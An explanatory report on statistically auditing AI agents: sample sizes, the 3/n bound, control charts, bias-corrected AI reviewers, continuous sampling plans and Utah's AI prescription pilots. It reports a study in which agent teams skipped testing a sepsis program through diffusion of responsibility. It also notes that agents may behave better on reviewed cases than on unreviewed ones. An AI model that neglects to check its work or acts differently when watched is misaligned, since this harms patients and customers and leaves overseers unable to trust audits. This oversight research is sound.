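They also argue that AI review should be compared with how well humans actually review. Human reviewers of scientific papers miss most of the errors that researchers deliberately insert, and they agree with one another only weakly. An AI reviewer could therefore be worth using despite its blind spots, as long as someone measures its error rate, for example by having experts check a random sample of what it approves.

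### When every agent leaves the checking to others

Adding agents can also reduce the amount of checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. In each team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmer agents each wrote one part.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a balance. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5 points or less with two other models.

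Transcripts suggest this happened because teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Teams tested less even though a run counted as tested if any one of the nine agents tested the program. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, meaning that each agent did its own part and none treated the whole program as its job.

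Ordinary review didn't reliably help. The researchers tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these closed the gap on the sepsis task, and neither did telling every programmer it was personally responsible for safety.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and wrote a safety specification that every agent received. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the basic team, averaged across models. The last column shows the difference that remained after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

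| Arrangement | Improvement in sepsis cases caught, in points | Improvement not explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with group chat | 13* | 3* |
| Team with safety lead | 26 | 6* |
| Team with safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 32 | 12 |

*Not statistically significant. The same is true of the single agent's 4 points.

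The safety lead seems to have worked mainly by getting someone to test and repair the whole program. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested, but it probably made each programmer more cautious about its own part. These different effects would explain why using both worked best.

The evidence from other tasks is weaker. On a second programming task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The combined remedy also helped on this task, but differences in testing and fixing explained less of the gap. Because the two goals conflicted, some of the teams' low scores may reflect a different choice about how to weigh them rather than a failure to check. All the models were Anthropic's, and another Claude model classified the behavior in the transcripts.

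If a company uses agents to review other agents, the results are a reason to make one of them responsible for the combined outcome. At the refund desk, that agent could compare each day's payments with the returns policy and the bank record, and have the power to stop further refunds if they don't match. A person would still have to answer for the outcome and check how well the reviewing agent works.

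## What can reviewing a sample of actions show?

By checking a sample, a reviewer can correct the errors in it and learn about the actions outside it. At the refund desk, a 5% sample is 200 decisions a day, which one person can check in under seven hours at two minutes each. The sample will contain about 6 of the day's 120 errors. Correcting those 6 saves at most $120 and leaves the other 114 uncorrected.

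Finding the causes of errors is worth much more. Suppose that 40 of the daily errors come from one ambiguous clause in the returns policy. The chance that a day's sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%, and five days of samples will include about ten of them. Rewriting the clause would save $800 a day. The reviewer therefore needs to correct each error and record why it happened.

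The sample also has to be random. If the shop reviewed only the cases that customers complained about, it would learn a lot about wrongly refused refunds and almost nothing about overpayments.

### How many cases are enough?

If a random sample of n cases has an error rate near p, the true rate will usually lie within a margin of the observed one. At 95% confidence,

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

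Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

Estimating an error rate of 3% to within one percentage point takes a sample of about 1,100 actions. One day's sample of 200 has a margin of error of 2.4 points, which is too wide to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 4% one. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many cases the agent decides. An agent that decides 40,000 cases a day also needs about 1,100 checks, which is a much smaller share of its work.

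At 200 checks a day, 1,100 checks take about six days, and they measure the error rate over only those days, which may not be typical. Suppose the rate is 1.3% on half of days and 4.7% on the rest, as in the earlier example of correlated errors. Five of the six days might have the higher rate. To estimate the long-run rate to within one percentage point, the shop would then need about 17 days of samples, and checking more cases each day would not help much.

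### When the sample contains no errors

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a simple rule:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/n

The result is an upper limit at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and said it works for samples of more than 30.

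So even if a sample of 200 refunds contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%. Tests of harmful behavior in AI models have the same limitation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still have a harm rate of 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest test it reviewed had 2,100 prompts, which would lower that figure to 0.14% if none of the answers were harmful. To show that the refund agent publishes the customer database less than once in a million actions, the shop would need three million clean checks, which would take 41 years at 200 a day.

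In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found experiments on how well people work with AI, read the papers and extracted the results. By October 2026 they had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Another agent then checked the results from 30 randomly chosen papers field by field and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size.

Finding no wrong values in a sample of 30 papers is good evidence against widespread mistakes. If one paper in five contained a wrong value, the chance of drawing 30 clean papers would be about 0.1%. But by the 3/n rule, up to 10% of papers could still contain one, and an exact calculation for a collection of 420 papers gives an upper limit of 38 papers.

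Papers are a safer unit to count than results, because an agent that misreads one table may get every result in that paper wrong, so the results are not independent. Thirty papers would contain about 140 results on average, and counting those instead would give 3/140, or about 2%, which could be too low.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the auditor would have recognized a wrong value. The auditor was Claude Fable 5.1, checking work by OpenAI models, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may make similar errors. If both models had misread a table in the same way, the error would have passed the AI audit. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked 30 papers themselves at each stage, but they call this a sanity check.

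A check of the extracted numbers can also find no errors and still miss studies that the agents wrongly left out. The agents screened 15,495 records and rejected about 13,000. In a separate audit of 30 screening decisions, the auditor disagreed with three. With so few cases, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

### How quickly does a sample reveal a change?

A supervisor also needs to know when the error rate has risen. Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Labs, introduced the *control chart* for this purpose in 1924. The chart plots the number of errors in each sample and raises an alarm when the number reaches a *control limit*, usually set three standard deviations above the average:

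control limit = np + 3√(np(1 − p))

A sample of 200 refunds with a 3% error rate contains 6 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The limit is 13.2, so 14 or more errors trigger an alarm. If the error rate doubles to 6%, a sample will contain 12 errors on average and reach 14 on about one day in three. The shop would wait an average of 3.2 days for the alarm, and the extra errors in that time would cost about $7,600.

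A lower limit shortens the delay but produces more false alarms, each of which sends someone to look for a cause that doesn't exist.

| Errors that trigger an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Chance of an alarm each day after errors double | Average wait for the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 days | 77% | 1.3 days |
| 12 | 54 days | 54% | 1.8 days |
| 14 | 322 days | 32% | 3.2 days |
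| 16 | 7 years | 15% | 6.7 days |

The best limit depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed doubling does. If looking into a false alarm takes an hour, a limit of 12 is probably better than 14, because it would save about $3,200 each time errors doubled and add only five or six false alarms a year. If an alarm shuts down the refund desk for a day, the shop may prefer 14. A larger sample can reduce both missed doublings and false alarms. With 400 checks a day and a limit of 23, the shop would notice a doubling on about six days in ten, with about as few false alarms as before.

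Small changes take much longer to notice. If the rate rises from 3% to 4%, the limit of 14 takes 32 days on average to trigger an alarm. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, reports that adding more alarm rules shortens the delay but greatly increases false alarms. It recommends charts that accumulate evidence from past samples. For example, the shop could subtract 7 from each day's error count and add the result to a running total that never goes below zero. An alarm at a total of 13 would detect the rise to 4% in roughly 11 days, with false alarms about as rare as before.

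For a planned test, such as a trial of a new version of the agent, the shop can work out the sample size in advance. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of noticing a real rise from p₀ to p₁,

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Noticing a rise from 3% to 6% takes about 380 cases, while noticing a rise from 3% to 4% takes about 2,800.

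That formula is for a single test. A supervisor who repeats the test after every new result will eventually get a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) tried a common version, which compares a moving window of recent results with the baseline, using a 5% threshold each time. On two datasets, this method raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the runs where nothing had changed. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that it also makes real changes harder to detect.

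The control limit assumes that errors are independent. If the refund desk alternates between days with a 1.3% error rate and days with a 4.7% error rate, the limit of 14 will produce a false alarm about every three weeks instead of once a year. A limit based on how much the daily counts have varied is therefore better.

A change in the reviewer may also cause an alarm. The agent will appear worse if the reviewer becomes stricter, and better if the reviewer is tired and misses errors. At a true error rate of 3%, a sample of 200 should have no errors only about once in 440 days, so a run of perfect samples is a reason to check the reviewing. The shop can have the reviewer recheck a few old cases with known answers to see whether the verdicts have changed.

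### Checking risky actions more often

Most of the cases in a random sample are very likely to be right. Suppose that 400 of the 4,000 daily refunds involve gift cards and have an error rate of 21%, while the other 3,600 have a rate of 1%. That makes 84 gift-card errors and 36 others, or 120 in all. A reviewer who checks 100 refunds from each group will find about 22 errors, compared with about 6 in a random sample of 200.

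But 22 errors in 200 cases is 11%, far above the true rate. To correct for the uneven sampling, the shop weights each group's error rate by the group's share of all cases:

overall rate = 0.1 × 21% + 0.9 × 1% = 3%

Uneven sampling can also make this estimate slightly more precise, as long as the other group still gets enough checks.

| Gift-card cases checked | Other cases checked | Errors found | Standard error of the overall rate |
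|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 6 | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 100 | 22 | 1.0 points |
| 180 | 20 | 38 | 2.0 points |

The last option finds the most errors but gives the worst estimate of the overall error rate. Its 20 checks of other cases would usually find no errors, although those cases account for 36 errors a day.

If the shop has no obvious category such as gift cards, it can group cases by the agent's stated confidence. The confidence scores don't have to be well calibrated, because the shop estimates each group's error rate from the reviewer's checks. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this on 8,000 exam answers from GPT-5.5, 80.5% of which were right. In thousands of simulated audits of 200 answers each, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when each confidence group received checks in proportion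 to its size. The gain was small, since a simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points.

Giving every group the same number of checks raised the typical error to 4.6 points, because groups with very few answers used up checks that the large groups needed. Sampling a small group more heavily makes sense when it has many errors or when each error is especially serious, but not just because it is small.

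### Correcting for what reviewers miss

So far, every reviewed case has received the right verdict. Now let c be the share of real errors that the reviewer catches and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly flags. Then

flagged share = cp + f(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − f) / (c − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI systems that grade other AI systems.

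Suppose the refund reviewer catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct decisions. At a true error rate of 3%, the reviewer flags 3.1% of cases. The two rates are close only because the false alarms nearly offset the missed errors, and about a third of the flags are wrong. If the true error rate doubles to 6%, the flagged share rises only to 5.1%, so the shop would underestimate the increase unless it used the formula.

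To apply the correction, the shop has to measure c and f on cases with known answers. When errors are rare, even a small mistake in f matters a great deal. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether two review comments were similar, and tested it on pairs with known answers. The judge recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. With only 94 cases, though, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. If a refund reviewer tested this way flagged 5.7% of cases, the shop couldn't tell whether the error rate was 3% or zero, because all the flags could be false alarms.

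The correction can even give impossible answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend items from a catalog, one part of the correction for a film catalog was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected error rates were below zero.

The shop can avoid much of this trouble by having a second person confirm every flag. This takes little time, since a day's sample produces only about six flags, and it brings f close to zero. The shop can then estimate c by planting known errors in the sample. If the reviewer catches 70% of them, the limit after a clean sample rises from 3/n to 3/(0.7n), or from 1.5% to 2.1% for 200 cases.

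No formula can correct for a reviewer that never reports the relevant errors. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 separate defects. Under the 3/n rule, the automated result would have implied that at most 3% of conversations had a defect. The correction formula doesn't work either, because c and f are both zero, so it divides zero by zero.

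The AI judge behind this system had recorded many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted suspected bugs in 125. Of these, 114 involved trouble with the cart or with confirming an order, such as refusing to place an order after the customer had confirmed it. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The check that could block a release did not use those scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Planting a few faulty orders would have revealed this gap before anyone relied on the zero.

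### Combining a few human checks with many AI checks

*Prediction-powered inference* combines AI checks of every refund with human checks of a few. The AI reviewer's flags provide a first estimate of the error rate, and the human checks measure how far that estimate is off:

estimated error rate = AI-flagged share of all cases + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) in the human sample

Suppose an AI reviewer flags 146 of 4,000 refunds as errors, or 3.65%. A person then checks a random sample of 200 of those refunds and finds 6 errors, while the AI flagged 7 in the same sample. The person's error rate is 0.5 percentage points lower than the AI's, so the combined estimate for all 4,000 refunds is 3.65% minus 0.5 points, or 3.15%.

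This estimate is right on average even if the AI reviewer is biased, because the human sample is used to measure and remove the bias (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, the 95% interval based on uncorrected AI predictions missed the true value.

How much the AI reviewer helps depends on how often it agrees with the person. The table uses the two AI reviewers from the previous section. One catches 89% of errors and misses the rest at random. The other shares the agent's misunderstanding and catches only 71 of the 120 errors. Both wrongly flag 1% of correct decisions.

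| Method, with 200 human checks | Margin of error | Human checks needed for the same margin without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks alone | ±2.4 points | 200 |
| With the AI reviewer that misses errors at random | ±1.6 points | about 450 |
| With the AI reviewer that shares the agent's misunderstanding | ±2.1 points | about 265 |

The shared misunderstanding makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the human reviewer reads the clause correctly.

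Most newer versions of the method also give the AI verdicts a weight, often called λ, that is smaller when they are less informative. In the second row, the best weight is about 0.73, which would narrow the margin to 1.4 points. A weight of zero gives the ordinary human estimate. Without a suitable weight, AI verdicts can make the estimate worse. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns of this risk when the added predictions are inaccurate.

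The same idea can speed up alarms, though not always by much. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitored a model while its questions became harder. With human labels alone, the alarm came about 250 steps after the model's error level passed the allowed limit. Adding AI verdicts cut the delay to about 220 steps.

Choi and colleagues found that AI judges often save no human work. Using the correction for c and f described above, they compared the number of human labels needed to measure a judge's error rates with the number needed to check the answers directly. Using the judge required fewer human labels in only six of 56 judge-model pairings on text questions, and in none on questions with images. The calculation favored the judges, since it ignored the resources needed to run them and to find suitable test cases.

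High accuracy was a poor guide to which judges would reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have been right almost as often.

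The choice between the two corrections depends partly on how often the shop changes its agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that measurements of c and f can in principle be reused for another agent if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs new human checks of each agent.

### Why agreement can't reveal shared misses

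Both methods need humans to check cases that the AI reviewer has passed. Many companies would rather have humans check only flagged cases, especially if several AI reviewers agree that the rest are fine. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves that checking only flagged cases leaves a gap that no number of AI reviewers can close.

If three AI reviewers all approve a refund, the shop sees the same three approvals whether the reviewers read the policy correctly or share a misunderstanding. It couldn't tell these cases apart even with unlimited data on how often the reviewers agree. To learn anything about their accuracy from agreement alone, the shop has to assume something about how their errors are related, and it can't test that assumption using the votes.

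Chang and Zhang illustrate the problem with an invented conference that receives 1,000 papers. Three AI reviewers together nominate 200, and human experts accept 120 of those. The experts' decisions show that 60% of the nominations were good, but not how many good papers were among the other 800. The AI reviewers may have found all the good papers or as few as 13% of them (120 of 920).

The overlap between the reviewers narrows this range. Each of them was the only one to nominate 30 of the accepted papers, each pair shared another 6, and all three nominated 12. Leaving aside the papers that the third reviewer nominated, the first found 30 alone, the second found 30 alone, and they found 6 together. If the two choose independently, the number that both missed is about

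30 × 30 / 6 = 150

Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. If papers that one reviewer finds are also easier for the other to find, the number missed is at least 150, and the reviewers found at most 44% of the acceptable papers. The reasoning fails if the reviewers specialize in different subjects, because their finds would overlap little even if they missed nothing.

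Without such assumptions, only human checks of papers that nobody nominated can show how many acceptable papers were missed. Checking a random sample of 192 of the 800 would estimate that number to within 50, with 95% confidence. The required sample size is the same whether there are three AI reviewers or 300. If at least 150 acceptable papers were missed, the 192 checks would also find at least 36 of them on average. A fourth AI reviewer similar to the first three would add at most 30 acceptable papers.

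At the refund desk, the AI reviewer that shares the agent's misunderstanding flags 110 cases a day and passes 3,890. If a person checks only the flagged cases, the shop learns that 71 are real errors but nothing about the 49 errors among the passed cases. A random sample of 200 passed cases would contain two or three of these errors. After five such samples, the shop could estimate the number missed each day to within about 27, which is rough but enough to show that the AI reviewer misses far more than the 13 errors expected if its misses were random.

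### Disasters, updates and watched agents

Reviewing a random sample of actions does little to prevent a single disastrous one. If the refund agent publishes the customer database once, a 5% sample has a 5% chance of including that action, and the review would usually come too late to prevent the harm.

Past samples are also weaker evidence about an agent after it changes. Suppose the shop checks 200 actions a day for one kind of severe error and never finds one. After 30 days it has 6,000 clean checks, and the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.05% on the error rate. If the shop then installs a new model, those checks were all of the old one. A shop that changes models every month could never get the limit below 0.05% for its current model unless it checked more cases or assumed that the new model was no worse than the old one. A change in the work, such as a sale that brings in unfamiliar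 products, causes the same problem.

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves the same on reviewed and unreviewed cases. This assumption can fail even if the agent isn't trying to evade review. If the shop's software asks the agent to explain its decision whenever a case is due for review, the agent may catch mistakes it would otherwise have made, making the sample look better than the rest of the work. Choosing cases from the log after the decisions have taken effect avoids this problem. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical limits on what agents can achieve in repeated attempts at a task, warns that such limits depend on assumptions that audits do not test. The shop can test whether the agent behaves the same under review by marking some cases for review in advance, choosing others afterward, and comparing the two error rates.

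## How much should be reviewed, and when can the share fall?

A random sample shows roughly how often the agent errs. The shop still has to decide which cases a person should check before the money goes out, and how much it can reduce checking as the agent's record improves.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that a check costs r, a case is wrong with probability p, the reviewer catches a share c of errors, and each error caught in time saves a loss of h. The average check then saves p × c × h, so a person should review an action before it takes effect if

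p × c × h > r

Two minutes of a reviewer's time costs $1 at $30 an hour. With a 3% error rate and a reviewer who catches 70% of errors, review pays when the possible loss is more than

$1 / (0.03 × 0.7) ≈ $48

If a wrong refund costs the shop its full amount, checking a $20 refund costs $1 but saves 42 cents on average, so the shop should let it through unchecked. Checking a $500 refund saves $10.50 on average.

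The product p × c is the share of checks that find a real error, so the shop doesn't need to know p and c separately. If an error costs $20 and a check costs $1, review saves money when more than one check in 20 finds an error.

The error rate should be specific to the type of case. In the earlier example, it was 21% for gift-card refunds and 1% for all others.

| Refunds | Cases a day | Error rate | Loss above which review pays |
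|---|---|---|---|
| Gift-card | 400 | 21% | $7 |
| Other | 3,600 | 1% | $143 |
| All | 4,000 | 3% | $48 |

Checking every gift-card refund would cost $400 a day and save about $1,180, even though each error costs only $20. Checking all 4,000 refunds would cost $4,000 but save $1,680.

As the agent improves, the loss threshold for review rises faster than the error rate falls, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. If the overall error rate fell to 1% and reviewers then caught only half of the errors, review would be worth its cost only for actions where an error would lose more than $200.

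Prior approval also makes customers wait. Suppose the delay costs 50 cents per case, and later review can still recover 90% of the loss. Later review is then worth its cost when the loss is above $53, and prior approval is better only above about $238. If nobody can undo the action, later review recovers nothing, and prior approval is worth its cost for any loss above $71.

The risk of a rare disaster can justify a check even when routine errors don't. If a command has a one-in-10,000 chance of deleting a database worth $1 million, and the reviewer would catch it 70% of the time, checking the command saves $70 on average.

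### All or nothing

It may seem prudent to compromise by reviewing half of the $20 refunds. But the average cost per case, when the shop reviews a share x of them, is

ph + x(r − pch)

Each increase in x changes the cost by the same amount, so the cheapest share is always either zero or 100%.

| Share of $20 refunds reviewed | Cost of review | Losses from remaining errors | Total a day |
|---|---|---|---|
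| None | $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Half | $2,000 | $1,560 | $3,560 |
| All | $4,000 | $720 | $4,720 |

For $500 refunds the order is reversed, and reviewing all of them is cheapest.

Factories have long used the same reasoning for parts from suppliers. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) calls it the *all-or-none rule* and credits the statistician W. Edwards Deming, who set it out in *Out of the Crisis*. The rule is usually stated for an inspector who catches every defect. Full inspection then saves money when the defect rate exceeds the cost of inspecting one item divided by the loss from one defect. At the refund desk, that threshold would be $1/$20, or 5%, and it rises to about 7% with a reviewer who catches 70% of errors.

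The rule holds only under certain conditions, most importantly here a known, stable error rate. If every case independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, finding two errors in the morning's sample doesn't change the 3% chance for each afternoon case, so sampling costs money and can't change any decision.

### Why sample at all?

Few supervisors know an agent's error rate that well, and the rate can change overnight. For example, the agent that misreads the returns policy on three days in every hundred gets every case wrong on those days. Its average error rate is 3%, so a supervisor who applied the all-or-none rule to that average would review nothing, and the shop would lose $80,000 on each bad day.

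Checking one case in every 200, soon after the agent decides it, would cost $20 a day. On a bad day, each check has a 70% chance of finding an error. If the shop stops the agent after three errors, it will need about four checks on average. By then, the agent will have decided about 860 cases, and the loss will be about $17,000. Over 100 days, the shop spends $2,000 on checks and avoids nearly $190,000 in losses, less whatever it costs to handle the waiting cases.

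The all-or-none rule still determines what the shop should do on each kind of day, and the sample is worth paying for because it shows which kind of day it is.

An inspection handbook from Western Electric, the telephone equipment manufacturer, notes that sampling is usually more economical than checking everything. It lists common exceptions, such as products just going into production and requirements so critical that a defect could injure someone. A new agent is like a product just going into production, since nobody has a record of its errors yet. That suggests starting with full review and cutting back as evidence accumulates.

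### Dodge's plan

In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Labs, published a plan that does this automatically. Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, describes its purpose as holding the share of defects in accepted products below a chosen figure. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) explains, the inspector follows three steps:

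1. Check every item until i items in a row are free of defects.
2. Then check only a fraction f of the items.
3. On finding a defect, go back to checking every item.

For a constant error rate p and a reviewer who catches everything, the average share of cases reviewed follows from the length of each phase. Getting i clean cases in a row takes an average of

[1 − (1 − p)^i] / [p(1 − p)^i]

cases, all of which the reviewer checks. The sampling phase then lasts an average of 1/(fp) cases, of which the reviewer checks 1/p. Dividing the number checked by the total number of cases gives

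average share reviewed = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i]

Suppose the refund desk uses i = 50 and f = 0.1. At a 3% error rate, full checking lasts about 120 cases and sampling lasts about 333. The reviewer checks about 34% of cases overall, and about 2% of all decisions are still wrong after corrections.

| Agent's error rate | Average share reviewed | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 0.4% |
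| 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 3% | 34% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

The remaining error rate never averages more than about 2.2%, because a worse agent gets more review. This limit holds even if the shop doesn't know the agent's error rate in advance.

The 2.2% limit holds only if the error rate stays constant and the errors are independent, a condition engineers call *statistical control*. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still guarantees a limit without that condition, but a higher one. In the worst case, an agent makes no errors while people check everything and nothing but errors once they start sampling. The reviewer then finds an error after ten sampling-phase cases on average, by which time nine have gone through, and the next 50 cases are clean. Nine wrong decisions therefore go through in every 60 cases, or 15%.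 Ordinary errors would hardly ever follow that pattern, but 2.2% is clearly too optimistic for an agent whose errors come in bursts. Derman, Johns and Lieberman worked out the limits for several variants that respond differently to a defective sampled item in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*.

The plan also depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer catches only 70% of errors, clean runs come sooner, so the average share reviewed falls from 34% to 24% and the remaining error rate rises to 2.5%. A reviewer who approves everything will get the share down to 10% after 50 cases and keep it there. The shop therefore has to plant known errors to check whether a clean run comes from a good agent or a careless reviewer.

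For $20 refunds at a steady 3% error rate, the plan costs more than it saves, even with perfect review. About 1,350 checks a day would cost $1,350 and save $810. The extra $540 a day limits how many customers get a wrong decision and provides protection if the error rate rises.

Staffing is harder, because sampling 10% of cases takes fewer than two reviewers but full checking at the agent's normal speed takes about 17. With two reviewers, the shop would have to slow the agent down whenever they found an error. That is probably acceptable for refunds, where a few hours' delay does little harm.

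### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

A medical pilot program in Utah uses a similar sequence. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one company to observe how an AI product performs. Under one such agreement, Nolla Health began offering AI-issued acne prescriptions on October 5, 2026. Adults answer health questions and upload photos of their face, and the AI chooses among preapproved topical treatments.

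The state and the press describe the stages somewhat differently. The press column below combines ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The state column comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which also covers a physical therapy pilot.

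| Stage | Press accounts | State's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | Physicians review prescriptions daily, after the AI issues them, for about 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the AI issues them |
| 3 | Physicians review a sample every week | Physicians review a sample of at least 10% every month |

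However much time has passed, the state also keeps a pilot in the first stage until physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, with no missed *hard stops*. A hard stop is a fixed rule that blocks a prescription or sends the patient to a physician, for instance when the patient is pregnant or has severe acne.

The table shows what could be concluded from a perfect record, counting one prescription per patient and ending the second stage with the 500th patient. The figures for the last stage are based on a hypothetical week in which Nolla issues 200 prescriptions and a physician checks 20 of them. The error rates in the third column are 95% upper limits from the 3/n rule.

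| Point in the pilot | Total checked | Highest plausible error rate if all were right | Chance that the checks include a one-in-1,000 error | Chance that they include a one-in-10,000 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 patients | 100 | 3% | 10% | 1% |
| After 500 patients | 500 | 0.6% | 39% | 5% |
| After 26 weeks of sampling | 1,020 | 0.3% | 64% | 10% |

If the second stage instead covers 500 further patients, the limit at its end is 0.5%. Either way, the first two stages can rule out common errors but will probably miss a harm that affects one patient in 1,000. During the 26 weeks of sampling, the AI would issue 5,200 prescriptions, and about five would contain such an error. The physician would see, on average, only one such error a year.

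A perfect record is also unlikely. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, there would be about four disagreements in the first 100 prescriptions, and only a 2% chance of none. Dodge's plan with i = 100 would require 100 agreements in a row, which at that rate would take nearly 1,500 patients on average. The 95% benchmark is more practical but less demanding. An AI with a true agreement rate of 93% would have a 29% chance of meeting it over 100 cases, but only about a 4% chance over 500.

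A disagreement may be a harmless difference of opinion between competent clinicians, so the missed hard stops matter more. But few patients will trigger those rules. If 2% of patients should trigger one, a sample of 500 includes only ten such cases, and catching all ten is consistent with missing up to 26% of them in general. Invented patients are a better test because testers can submit as many as they like. The state says independent auditors will stress-test the guardrails. Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. If those cases were representative and produced no severe errors, the upper limit on the severe error rate would be about 0.03% for the version tested.

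Physicians who approve a prescription can't yet see what it does to the patient, and may miss a pregnancy that the patient hasn't mentioned. Weekly check-ins with patients could reveal some of the harm that agreement rates don't measure.

### When should full review come back?

Under Dodge's plan, a single error brings back full checking. Utah's threshold is much higher, as the pilot pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns to 100% physician review only after a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event. For other reports of harm or disagreement, physicians review only the individual case. This is reasonable if most disagreements are minor, but it means that any gradual decline in the AI's performance has to be detected from the sample.

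A small sample would be slow to detect a rise in the disagreement rate. Suppose a new model doubled the rate from 4% to 8%. With 20 checks a week and an alarm set at four disagreements in a week, the alarm would take about 14 weeks on average to go off, and the AI would issue another 2,800 prescriptions in that time. Checks from before the update wouldn't help, because they measured the old model. A supervisor could avoid this delay by returning every substantially new model to full review, as a factory might inspect every unit of a new product.

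The state can control such changes through its contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which binds the company to its safety protocol. All parties must approve any amendment in writing. Whether a new model needs that approval depends on how specifically the protocol describes the system.

Utah has tightened the conditions for reducing review in one pilot. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and physicians were originally going to stop approving each renewal in advance after 250 in total. The state now requires 250 within each group of medications. After those 250, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians will review a random sample of about 10%. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, finding no errors would have left an upper limit of about 11% on the error rate in any one group.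 With no errors in 250 renewals per group, the limit is 1.2%.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot in April 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That answers the concern about the first phase but leaves open whether the evidence from it will justify the later ones.

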